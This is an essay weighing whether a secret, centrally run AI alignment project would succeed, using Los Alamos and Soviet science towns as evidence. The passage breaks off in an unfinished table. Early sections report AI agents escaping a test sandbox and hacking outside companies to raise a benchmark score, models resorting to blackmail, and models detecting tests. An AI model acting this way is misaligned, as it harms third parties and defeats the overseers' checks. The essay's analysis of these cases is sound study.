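# Would an Isolated, Centrally Funded AI Alignment Project Produce Results?

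## What is the idea, and what would count as a result?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the research happens inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and smaller groups work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Some people think this arrangement will not solve the problem in time. They propose instead a single organisation, run by one or more governments, that would hold most of the money, people and authority for alignment work. In some versions the project would also be closed to outsiders and secret, like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

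### The alignment problem

The problem arises because developers train AI models instead of programming them rule by rule. During training, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure rates it, and software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) so that the next output scores slightly better. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), compares the study of such systems to neuroscience, in that researchers discover small mechanisms but do not have a full description of the whole.

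Pachocki sees generalisation as the central difficulty. A model learns from situations its trainers thought of and then has to work in others. Companies currently use two main methods. The first is to score the model's behaviour against written principles during training, usually with another AI as judge. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covered. The second is to train the model on texts meant to instil good dispositions, but later training on very hard objectives can change those dispositions to fit the objective.

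Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports an example from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Pachocki adds that the agents kept to one of their limits, which was not to manipulate people. They had learned that prohibition but not the broader one that would have kept them out of other companies' computers.

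Companies might fail to fix this in time partly because of their incentives. A company can sell a useful model without having solved alignment, and one that slows down for safety work loses ground to rivals that do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns of a commercial race to the bottom. He also worries that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. Many people inside the industry share the worry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

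Outside graders are harsher. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded nine companies on "existential safety" and gave two a D+, one a D and six an F. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grades assess company practice, not whether the companies' research works.

Universities have a different handicap, since few can afford the computing power to train or study frontier models. In 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raised another early complaint, claiming that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders assumed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

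The premise is open to dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that scenarios in which people lose control of AI are only weakly plausible so far, though it recommends continued monitoring. Anyone who accepts that finding has little reason to want a crash programme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei takes the risks seriously but thinks developers and governments can make them very small by making the right choices.

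### Five features that usually come as a bundle

*Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes a mild version of the central project. The institute would employ hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, including people hired away from work on making AI more capable, and give them as much computing power as the top companies have. It would be somewhere safe from global catastrophes, with good housing, food and healthcare. The proposal does not require staff to work in secret or cut contact with colleagues elsewhere. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, likewise uses "Manhattan Project" to describe the scale of the response he wants, though other people associate the term with a fenced site and armed guards.

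It helps to take the bundle apart:

- Large funding means enough money that salaries and computing power stop limiting the work.
- One place means that the researchers work at a single site.
- One direction means that a single leadership decides what they work on.
- Isolation means cutting researchers off from outsiders, by location, by rules on contact, or both.
- Secrecy means withholding results from people outside the project. Withholding them from colleagues inside it, unless their own task needs them, is a further step called compartmentalisation.

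Each of these can exist without the others, as a rough sorting of some real and proposed arrangements shows.

| Arrangement | Large funding | One place | One direction | Isolation | Secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos, the bomb project's laboratory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CERN | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Human Genome Project | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Frontier AI company | yes | partly | yes | no | partly |
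| Antarctic station in winter | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The proposed alignment institute | yes | yes | partly | no | no |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is funded by some two dozen governments and publishes its results. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, did the same without a single site. Laboratories in several countries worked to a common plan and released their data. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* recommends the genome project as a model for AI and calls nuclear weapons a counterproductive analogy.

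AI companies keep secrets without isolating their staff. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect that reasoning from pressure in training, so that researchers could keep using it to monitor the model, and the secondary reason was to stop rivals from training their own models on it. The people who built the model lived in ordinary cities and could leave for a competitor. Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders in. Amodei reports that it has begun working with outside evaluators under a commitment to give them access much like an employee's.

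So a government can fund a large alignment effort and house it in one place without isolating it. Evidence that concentration helps research therefore doesn't yet show that isolation helps.

### The extreme version, which is fiction

The largest version of the full bundle comes from dath ilan, a fictional world invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. In the story, a caste called the Keepers is responsible for thinking about dangerous ideas. Their head calls a closed emergency assembly of 324 representatives and tells them that civilisation must turn from thriving to surviving. She asks them to halt several technologies and greatly increase surveillance. She also asks that about a fifth of the ablest people, present and future, appear to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security. She withholds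 her full reasons because giving them would add risk.

This is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its author finds attractive. Yudkowsky also gave dath ilan a single world government and an average intelligence equivalent to an IQ of 143. One character cites a 97% chance that the world's frozen dead will eventually live again, and Yudkowsky has reportedly confirmed that this stands for the chance of dath ilan solving alignment. He could have chosen any number. Brennan's *dark ilan* uses the same setting to opposite effect, retelling the secret AI laboratory as a conspiracy, with a former cheese inspector living inside it because he found out too much.

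Even the most secretive version of the idea, Yudkowsky's first telling, lets outsiders check some of the work for errors. The narrator guesses that the authorities hid all talk of advanced AI but deliberately publicised the basic theory their AI developers relied on, so that as many people as possible would check it.

### Three levels of result

Whether such a project would produce results depends heavily on what counts as a result. The lowest standard is producing useful papers, data or tools. One example is automated auditing, in which one AI puts a second into tempting situations and a third judges how the second behaved. Almost any well-funded group of able people will produce something of this kind, so a funder would learn little from seeing a project meet this standard.

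A harder target is a method that works on current models. Companies have had real success here without a central project. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports that the company's models improved markedly on automated audits between May and November 2025. His team added some targeted training data to address one failure, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful steps such as blackmail, and the measured rate was essentially zero from the next model on. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period.

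The hacking incident of July 2026 showed that the success had limits, and Amodei says that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had already argued that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

The most demanding result would be good grounds to believe, before anyone relies on a system more capable than people, that it will behave as intended. Good behaviour so far is not enough. Leike describes present work as alignment on "easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what their models produce. Once they cannot, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Tests have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and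 colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. RESI, a new nonprofit institute led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, points out that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. It wants to design systems whose safety properties people can analyse in advance.

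In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith considers the problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents (far better than any expert at nearly every mental task), can safely draw on those agents' main abilities, have access to the main benefits, and have not lost control to AIs that nobody intended to seek power. This definition does not require a guarantee for every more powerful system that comes later. Carlsmith also describes two lesser outcomes that are not failures. People can avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by building them and using them only for limited tasks or under tight confinement. A central project could therefore be worth its cost even without a solution, because a well-supported finding that nobody knows how to build these systems safely would be a strong reason to avoid building them.

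Researchers disagree about how far off justified confidence is. Leike hopes people can take a shortcut by building an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then having it work on aligning superintelligence. He thinks such an AI is near. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not believe that high confidence is only a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the research, and wants many years of slowdown. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Part of this disagreement comes from different standards, since it is easier to greatly reduce a risk than to be confident that it is small. But the timing matters a good deal for a central project, which would use part of any short window to hire people and build a site.

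### How history can mislead

Proposals for a central project rely on historical examples, but the historical record suffers from survivorship bias. Successes are remembered, while failed secret programmes can stay hidden, and the people who ran them have good reason to keep them that way. If there were 20 secret projects and 20 open ones, with 4 successes in each group, and historians learned of everything except 12 of the 16 secret failures, secret projects would appear to succeed half the time (4 of 8) and open ones a fifth of the time (4 of 20), even though the true rates were equal. The bias can also run the other way, because some secret successes stay hidden for decades, as Britain's wartime codebreaking did until the 1970s.

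The other problem is confounding. Los Alamos got its money, its wartime urgency and its isolation at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone which of them caused its success. Governments also tend to isolate projects they already consider important and achievable, and such projects might have done well anywhere. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. Better evidence comes from cases where one feature changed while the rest stayed roughly the same, such as when scientists suddenly lost contact with foreign colleagues, or when a government ordered some inventions kept secret and let similar ones go public.

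An isolated project should therefore be compared with an open one that has the same people, money and computing power over the same years. Comparing it with today's smaller effort would credit isolation with any results that came from the larger budget. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his estimate that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. This estimate supports effort and coordination, both of which an open project could supply.

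Once a safety method is published, other companies can adopt it, and Amodei builds much of his strategy on this. A secret project would have to replace that benefit somehow. Secrecy may have a benefit too. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with progress in AI generally. For instance, training on human ratings of a model's answers was key to making the early AI assistants. If alignment research keeps advancing AI in this way, publishing it also speeds up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe.

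## Why did Los Alamos succeed, and how much did isolation contribute?

The first scientists reached Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, in March 1943, and they tested a bomb in July 1945. Supporters of a closed alignment project can cite that remarkable record, but the laboratory was a small part of the Manhattan Project, and physicists already knew much of the science it needed before the Army closed off the site.

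### The size of the project

The American Institute of Physics guide *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists government committees on uranium going back to October 1939. For nearly three years the government mostly paid for modest research contracts. In 1942 the Army took over the work and put Leslie Groves, an officer in its engineering corps, in charge. That December President Roosevelt ordered an initial $500 million for the project, according to the Nuclear Museum. The first test came 69 months after the first committee, and Los Alamos was open for the last 28 of those months.

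Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses an Army personnel report to show that the project grew from almost nobody in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 people in mid-1944. He estimates that Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2% of the peak. Because workers came and went constantly, roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

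Los Alamos's share of the money was small too. These are the costs to the end of 1945, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

| Site or item | Main work | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | designing and assembling bombs | $74 million | 4% |
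| Other research and development | mostly in university laboratories | $70 million | 4% |
| Raw materials, heavy water, overhead | supplying and running the rest | $167 million | 9% |

At its peak, the Manhattan Project spent more in one month than Los Alamos cost in the entire war. It spent $111 million in August 1944, according to figures that the historian Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article.

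About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce bomb material. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said something similar to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Los Alamos accounted for about a twenty-fifth of the cost. That doesn't mean its contribution was small, since the plants would have been useless without a working design, but a project that copied only Los Alamos would leave out most of what the Manhattan Project paid for.

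### What existed before the fence

Fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives the bomb its energy, was public knowledge. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and journals around the world reported it early in 1939. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the official American report of 1945, in which the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that the scientific world already knew the principal facts, but that this knowledge had many gaps and inaccuracies.

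Researchers on ordinary campuses filled some of the largest gaps in knowledge. They worked in secret but lived among the general public. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium at Berkeley, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago.

Secrecy also came well before the money. American physicists began withholding their fission papers in 1940, but the decision to build the weapon, with a budget to match, came in late 1942. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* notes that histories which start with the earliest fission research obscure this distinct change of direction. Secrecy alone had not produced a bomb programme in the two years before that decision.

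The scientists also arrived prepared. The laboratory's official history, by a former administrator (Hawkins 1946), describes research groups coming from Princeton, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Purdue and elsewhere. They brought their instruments, including a cyclotron on loan from Harvard, which let them start much earlier than they otherwise could have. In April 1943 Robert Serber, from Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley, lectured the newcomers on the existing theory. His estimates of how much material a bomb would need turned out to be about right, which Hawkins attributes partly to good fortune and partly to how far the basic theory had already advanced.

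That left a great deal of measurement and engineering, much of it in areas nobody had explored, and the existing arrangement was bad at this. In 1942 at least nine universities and institutes were working on the physics of the bomb under separate contracts. Hawkins reports that the lack of a single organisation in one place seriously hampered even the preliminary work, and that the ordnance work would have been impossible without one. This is the best evidence from Los Alamos for putting researchers together, but it is not evidence for isolating them from the outside world.

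### Several bets at once

In October 1942, soon after his appointment, Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the amount of material needed for each bomb. He expected the estimate to be within 25 or 50%, but they told him it was probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

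The project's leaders could not rely on a single method in these conditions, so they funded several. A bomb needed either plutonium, which had to be made in reactors, or a rare form of uranium, which had to be separated from the common form. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate the uranium. James Conant, a science administrator who helped oversee the work, warned in 1942 that anyone who dropped some of the leading methods early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The Army later built plants for two of the separation methods at the same time as the plutonium reactors, and it started construction before the research was finished.

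Los Alamos also pursued several designs at once. Its priority was the gun design, which shoots one piece of bomb material into another. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb for the longer term.

Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose each method has a 40% chance of working in time, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* methods works is then 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which comes to 40% for one method, 64% for two, 78% for three and 87% for four. The second method adds 24 points and the fourth only 9. This fits the conclusion of economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who found in the 1950s that the benefit of extra approaches falls quickly after three or four. The sums depend heavily on independence, though. If every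 method shares the same hidden flaw, funding four is hardly better than funding one. (Whether alignment has several independent methods to bet on is a separate question.)

Lenfle stresses that urgency drove all this. With more time, the managers would probably have paid for more basic research before building anything, and would have finished the bomb years later.

### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 both routes to a bomb were in trouble. The project had a design for a uranium bomb, but none of its plants was enriching uranium enough. Plutonium would soon be available, but in April Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and the nuclei split spontaneously about five times as often as those in the tiny cyclotron samples it had used before. In a gun design, the chain reaction would therefore start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Three more months of measurements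 confirmed this, which left the project without a design for a plutonium bomb.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks. He moved most of its resources to implosion, which some staff doubted could work, and set up committees to coordinate the effort. On 18 July he told Groves that the laboratory should wind down the plutonium gun programme so that it could restart the work at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. The laboratory settled on an implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July.

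The uranium route was also in trouble, and in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation process that the project had discarded early on but Philip Abelson had kept developing for the Navy. It couldn't enrich uranium enough by itself, but it could give the other plants better starting material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, which cost about $16 million, less than 1% of the project's budget. The project then ran the three enrichment processes, which had begun as rivals, in sequence.

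Lenfle argues that earlier writers described parallel approaches as a race in which managers eventually pick the winner, and so missed that the managers in 1944 combined methods, added one they had rejected and moved people between them. If they had insisted on a single winning method for uranium, they might not have found one. This account of what happened is persuasive, but it comes from one famous success with an almost unlimited budget, and a failed project could have been just as flexible.

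The Manhattan Project also went against the usual idea of a well-run central project, since Groves and Oppenheimer used their authority mostly to change the plan. Lenfle and Loch's *Lost Roots* contrasts the methods of projects like this one with modern project management, which fixes the goal at the outset and then approves the work phase by phase. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and Loch's observation that experienced managers react with distaste when they hear how the project worked.

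### Who was allowed to know what

Groves normally compartmentalised work, and in his 1962 memoir he defended this as a way to keep people on their own tasks as well as to protect secrets. Wellerstein found that turnover among construction workers at the factories averaged 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. With so many people leaving, the Army couldn't protect secrets by sealing workers in, so it had little alternative to keeping the secrets from them.

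The scientists bound for Los Alamos would not accept limits on sharing information within the laboratory. Many had already done war research elsewhere and, according to Hawkins, had become convinced that such limits were harmful. The Army would not accept an ordinary open laboratory. The two sides agreed that scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory in exchange for tighter restrictions on contact with the outside. Groves also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, so no officer would control what the scientists said to each other.

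The main symbol of this freedom was a weekly colloquium, where anyone who attended regularly could get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins admits that it was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and looked like the greatest hazard to security. It was valuable because it gave people a sense of common effort, and Groves accepted it for much the same reason. But only staff with scientific degrees or equivalent training could attend, and speakers sometimes left out figures of military value. Piccolo (2022) reports in *Guarding Science* that badges marked the difference, with white buttons for scientists, administrators and their secretaries, and bronze ones for the operators of the steam plant.

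There was no compartmentalised laboratory comparable to Los Alamos, so the effect of the colloquium is a matter of judgement. But Oppenheimer probably could not have moved most of the laboratory to a new problem in two weeks if its members had understood only the problems they were already working on.

An episode at Oak Ridge gives more direct evidence of the danger of compartmentalisation. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described it in a 1975 talk. Emilio Segrè, a senior colleague, visited the plant and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution without special care. Nobody had told them what the material was for, or that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Some of the officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that a chain reaction takes much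 less uranium in solution, because water slows the neutrons.

Physicists at Los Alamos worked out safe quantities and sent Feynman to inspect the plant, where he found that the staff were storing dangerous amounts close together. Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officers agreed, Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers changed their plans. Feynman told this story thirty years later and was known to enjoy a good story, so he may have embellished some details. It is still believable that the staff needed to know about the danger to guard against it.

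### What isolation cost, and what it bought

Isolation was perhaps the first requirement for the site because Los Alamos was to be the most secret part of the project, according to Hawkins in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). The Army had other requirements, such as a large testing ground and distance from the coast. Hawkins thinks more accessible places might have met these, but that the security policy of the time made inaccessibility a deciding factor.

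Isolation made nearly everything harder. The staff who bought equipment worked in Los Angeles and could not visit the laboratory or know what it did, and in 1943 a review committee blamed that office for serious and avoidable delays. The laboratory could not send recruiters to universities. It doubled in size about every nine months, but a housing shortage on the mesa constantly slowed hiring.

Groves also isolated Los Alamos from the rest of the project, and this did more direct harm to the work. From June 1943 the laboratory could exchange information with its counterpart in Chicago only on listed subjects and through named representatives. The laboratory's estimates of when bomb material would arrive were vague and contradictory, and its governing board complained that it could not make a schedule and that unnecessary delays would certainly follow. Oppenheimer did not get permission to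 visit the plants at Oak Ridge until November.

Los Alamos also benefited a good deal from outsiders. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr first visited, in December 1943, he found that the staff were so busy with small practical problems that they had neglected the fission process itself. His interest led to new experiments that resolved many open questions. Most of the physicists specialized in the nucleus and knew little about how fluids move, which mattered for implosion. Hawkins credits most of the intuitive understanding of that subject to two consultants, Geoffrey Taylor from Britain and John von Neumann. So the laboratory did well partly because it made exceptions to its isolation for people it needed, although the British mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy.

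Despite these drawbacks, isolation let staff talk freely within the site. It may also have helped morale. Hawkins describes staff and families who looked forward to building a community in the wilderness, but the review committee thought the isolation and military setting made a good scientific atmosphere harder to maintain.

For about a year and a half, Los Alamos banned staff from travelling outside the local area or seeing outside acquaintances, except on business or in a personal emergency. It lifted these rules in the autumn of 1944, early in the push on implosion, and still had a bomb ready to test the following July. Too much else changed at the same time for this to prove anything, but it gives no sign that strict personal isolation was driving the results. The physical barrier was also imperfect. Piccolo quotes Feynman's recollection of walking out through the gate and back in through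 a hole in the fence until the sergeant noticed.

### The German programme

Germany started its own secret uranium programme in 1939. It had excellent physicists, notably Werner Heisenberg, though it had driven many others into exile, some of whom were working for the Allies. The programme employed several dozen scientists, spread across institutes that competed for the same scarce uranium and heavy water. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research.

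Wellerstein thinks Germany's lack of an industrial programme to build a bomb mattered more than how well Heisenberg understood chain reactions. German scientists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not very far off.

Secrecy clearly wasn't enough to make the German programme succeed. The programme was also divided, but a united one with the same budget would almost certainly have failed too, because Germany was short of resources and under air attack, and its leaders never committed to building the plants. The comparison with Los Alamos is therefore better evidence about money and commitment than about organisation.

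### Which of the five features mattered

Large funding is the strongest explanation for Los Alamos's success. Both kinds of bomb needed material that only enormous new plants could make, and no way of organizing the scientists could have replaced those plants.

Unified direction also looks essential. Lenfle argues that somebody had to understand how the whole project fitted together and have the power to move resources between its parts. The changes of 1944 support this. It may be harder to give anyone such power now. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, warn that the same methods may not repeat some of these successes, because huge projects in the 1940s and 1950s served national priorities and had a simpler set of stakeholders.

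Having physicists, chemists and engineers in one place mattered for designing the bomb, because they had to solve problems together. The Manhattan Project as a whole did not need a single location and used several hundred sites.

Isolation probably contributed little directly. The Chicago laboratory, part of the same wartime project, did pioneering work in the middle of a city. Isolation did help indirectly, because the Army would hardly have allowed open discussion at Los Alamos if the site had not been remote and fenced. But that was the Army's condition, and a sponsor who doesn't insist on secrecy has no need to impose it.

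Secrecy is harder to judge. It was meant to keep the bomb from enemies, and for most of the war the Americans could not know how far behind Germany was. It mostly hindered research, though scientists at the time argued over how much. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, complained that compartmentalisation had slowed the work, while Groves thought it had helped.

Historians disagree more about who deserves the credit. Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that many histories emphasize the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos, while Groves saw their work as one crucial component among many. Wellerstein tends to agree and suggests that secrecy helped to create the popular emphasis on the scientists. The government could publish much of the physics in 1945 because physicists around the world already knew it, but it left out the chemistry, the metallurgy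 and the construction of the plants. Los Alamos staff also did much of their early business orally and destroyed some records to protect the secret, so even the laboratory's own historians later had difficulty working out what had happened.

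## What did the Soviet closed cities and science towns produce?

Los Alamos is a single case, and its wartime form lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union ran research towns for about half a century. Only some had fences and guards, so in principle we can learn more about isolation from them than from one laboratory.

*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) studies 95 of these "science cities" in what is now Russia. They were medium-sized towns where the government concentrated research institutes, usually around a military speciality such as nuclear physics, rockets or chemistry. In a 2018 working paper, Schweiger and colleagues report that planners converted existing settlements for about two-thirds of the towns and built the rest from scratch. The planners also tried to give residents better flats, shops and cultural life than people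 had elsewhere.

A closed city was a town that the state sealed off, whether or not anyone did research there. Outsiders needed permission to enter, new residents needed clearance from the KGB, foreigners could not enter, and residents had to keep their home town secret. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that these cities adopted the physical isolation and evasive language of the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps. Most science towns were not closed in this sense. In an appendix, Schweiger and colleagues mark only 23 of the 95 as ever having been closed.

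### Arzamas-16 and the stolen design

In 1946 the Soviet government put its bomb laboratory in Sarov, a small monastery town east of Moscow. It removed the town from maps and later gave it the code name Arzamas-16, after Arzamas, a town some 60 km away. The laboratory's first bomb exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The first Soviet atomic bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, had described in detail to Soviet intelligence. The scientists at Arzamas-16 had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the country's leaders wanted the one they knew would work, so the laboratory did not test its own design until 1951.

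The bomb's design came from espionage, which the historian David Holloway estimates saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The country still had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants to make the plutonium. It used prisoners for much of the construction. Few of the scientists knew about the stolen material, so most worked through the physics themselves, which also served as a check on the spies' reports.

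The Soviet hydrogen bomb owed less to spying than the atomic bomb did. Arzamas-16 tested a partly thermonuclear bomb of its own design in 1953 and a more powerful two-stage bomb in 1955. Historians still disagree about whether hints from abroad helped with the two-stage design, but the laboratory was clearly able to do original work by then.

In the 1950s the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, beyond the Urals. Schweiger and colleagues describe Snezhinsk as a double of Sarov, meant to keep the work going if an enemy destroyed either town and to make the two compete. The government was duplicating a whole laboratory, much as the Manhattan Project had backed several methods at once.

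A weakness of Arzamas-16 as a precedent for alignment is that its staff knew from the start that their problem had a solution, and they had a stolen description of one. No alignment project could start that way, because nobody has solved alignment yet.

### Prison design bureaus

A sharashka was a secret laboratory or design bureau whose scientists and engineers were prisoners. The secret police took them from camps and jails and assigned them technical problems. The prisoners got better food than in the camps and had some hope of early release. The first sharashkas date from around 1930.

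The best-known results are aircraft. Vladimir Petlyakov, arrested in 1937, led a group of prisoners in Moscow that designed a high-altitude fighter. Officials then ordered the group to turn it into a dive bomber within about six weeks. It became the Pe-2, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 during the Second World War.

This was a technical success, so confinement doesn't stop capable people from doing good engineering to a clear specification. But Petlyakov was already a leading designer before his arrest, and there is no reason to think prison improved his work. In the same wave of arrests, the state killed the two heads of the country's main rocket institute. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, barely survived a gold mine in the far east before the police moved him to a sharashka. The bureaus recovered some of the talent that the state was otherwise destroying,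 so any assessment of them should count the engineers who died as well as the aircraft.

### Zelenograd and the price of copying

Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, was the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley. The government founded it in 1958 and made it a centre for microelectronics in the early 1960s, after Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union, helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back the plan. The town had research institutes, factories and a technical university close together. It did a lot of military work, but the appendix by Schweiger and colleagues does not list it as a closed city.

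Zelenograd's engineers could design original machines. In the 1970s they developed a family of small computers with its own instruction set (the basic commands a processor carries out). Around the start of the 1980s, their ministry told them to switch to the instruction set of the PDP-11, an American minicomputer, and Zelenograd's best-known processors are compatible with that machine. The government had made a similar choice for large computers in the late 1960s, when it based its main line on IBM's System/360.

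Copying American designs let compatible Soviet machines run software that Americans had already written, but it also kept the Soviet industry behind. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, and a factory needs four years to get a copy of a foreign chip into production, the original makers will have doubled the number twice by the time the copy appears. The copyist will therefore always be selling chips a quarter as dense as the original makers' newest ones. Extra effort closes this gap only if it makes the copying faster.

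This is why espionage served the bomb programme much better than the computer industry. The Soviet Union needed to catch up with a bomb design only once, but it had to catch up with chips every few years, and stolen samples did not come with the skill to manufacture them cheaply and in large numbers. Historians argue about whether the decision to copy caused the lag or whether weak manufacturing would have caused it anyway. I don't blame concentration for either the copying or the weak manufacturing, since Silicon Valley was concentrated too. But the ministry's order shows a danger of unified direction, because a mistake by one office can affect a whole industry.

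### Akademgorodok, the comparatively open town

The Academy of Sciences began building Akademgorodok ("academic town") in 1957 in the woods outside Novosibirsk, in Siberia, with institutes for mathematics, physics, biology and economics within walking distance of one another. It had no fence, its scientists published in open journals, and foreign colleagues could visit.

One of its best results is electron cooling. Gersh Budker, who directed the nuclear physics institute, proposed in 1966 that physicists could make a beam of heavy particles narrower and more uniform by running a beam of electrons alongside it. The electrons absorb the heavy particles' random motion. His institute demonstrated this in 1974. Because the work was public, CERN and American laboratories could test and build on it, and accelerators around the world still use the technique.

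The town also sheltered geneticists. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, had the support of the Soviet leadership, and geneticists elsewhere had lost their laboratories. Akademgorodok opened an institute of cytology and genetics in its first year. Khrushchev had its director removed, but the institute survived. Distance from Moscow probably helped, so isolation did some good here by protecting researchers from their own government. That protection was limited. In 1968, after 46 residents signed a letter protesting against a political trial, the Communist Party punished signatories and tightened its control over the town.

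### Ninety-five towns and their matches

Four cases can't settle much, especially since someone else could choose four different ones. The study by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia covers nearly all the towns and is the best quantitative work on their lasting effects.

The programme's effect is hard to measure because the government did not pick sites at random. Science towns tended to lie in more urban and industrial parts of Russia, which would probably be richer today anyway. But writing for CEPR, a network of economists, the three describe a trade-off between secrecy and usability, in which officials preferred places that were hard to spy on or easy to control, and economic promise played no part. So if two places looked alike in the 1940s and 1950s and only one became a science town, the other is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the programme.

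To find such pairs, the economists collected data on each municipality's location, climate and railways, its population in 1897, 1926, 1939 and 1959, and its factories, universities and bank branches around the time of the programme. They combined the differences between two places into a single distance score, weighting each difference by how much municipalities usually vary on it. They then matched each science town to the ordinary municipality with the lowest score. The two also had to agree exactly on five yes-or-no features, including whether they were closed, and had to lie at least 50 km apart, so that a science town's influence on its neighbours would not distort the comparison. The economists estimated the programme's effect as the average difference between a science town and its match.

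The published analysis leaves out four towns known only by code names, such as Omsk-5, because nobody could identify their locations. It also leaves out the academic towns in four Siberian capitals, including Akademgorodok, because they are districts of large cities and have no separate statistics. It matches 78 of the remaining 84 municipalities.

The table gives the main differences. The pay and night-light figures come from the published version, and the others from the 2018 working paper, which used a slightly different set of 83 pairs.

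| Measure | Science towns compared with their matches | Closed towns in the data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
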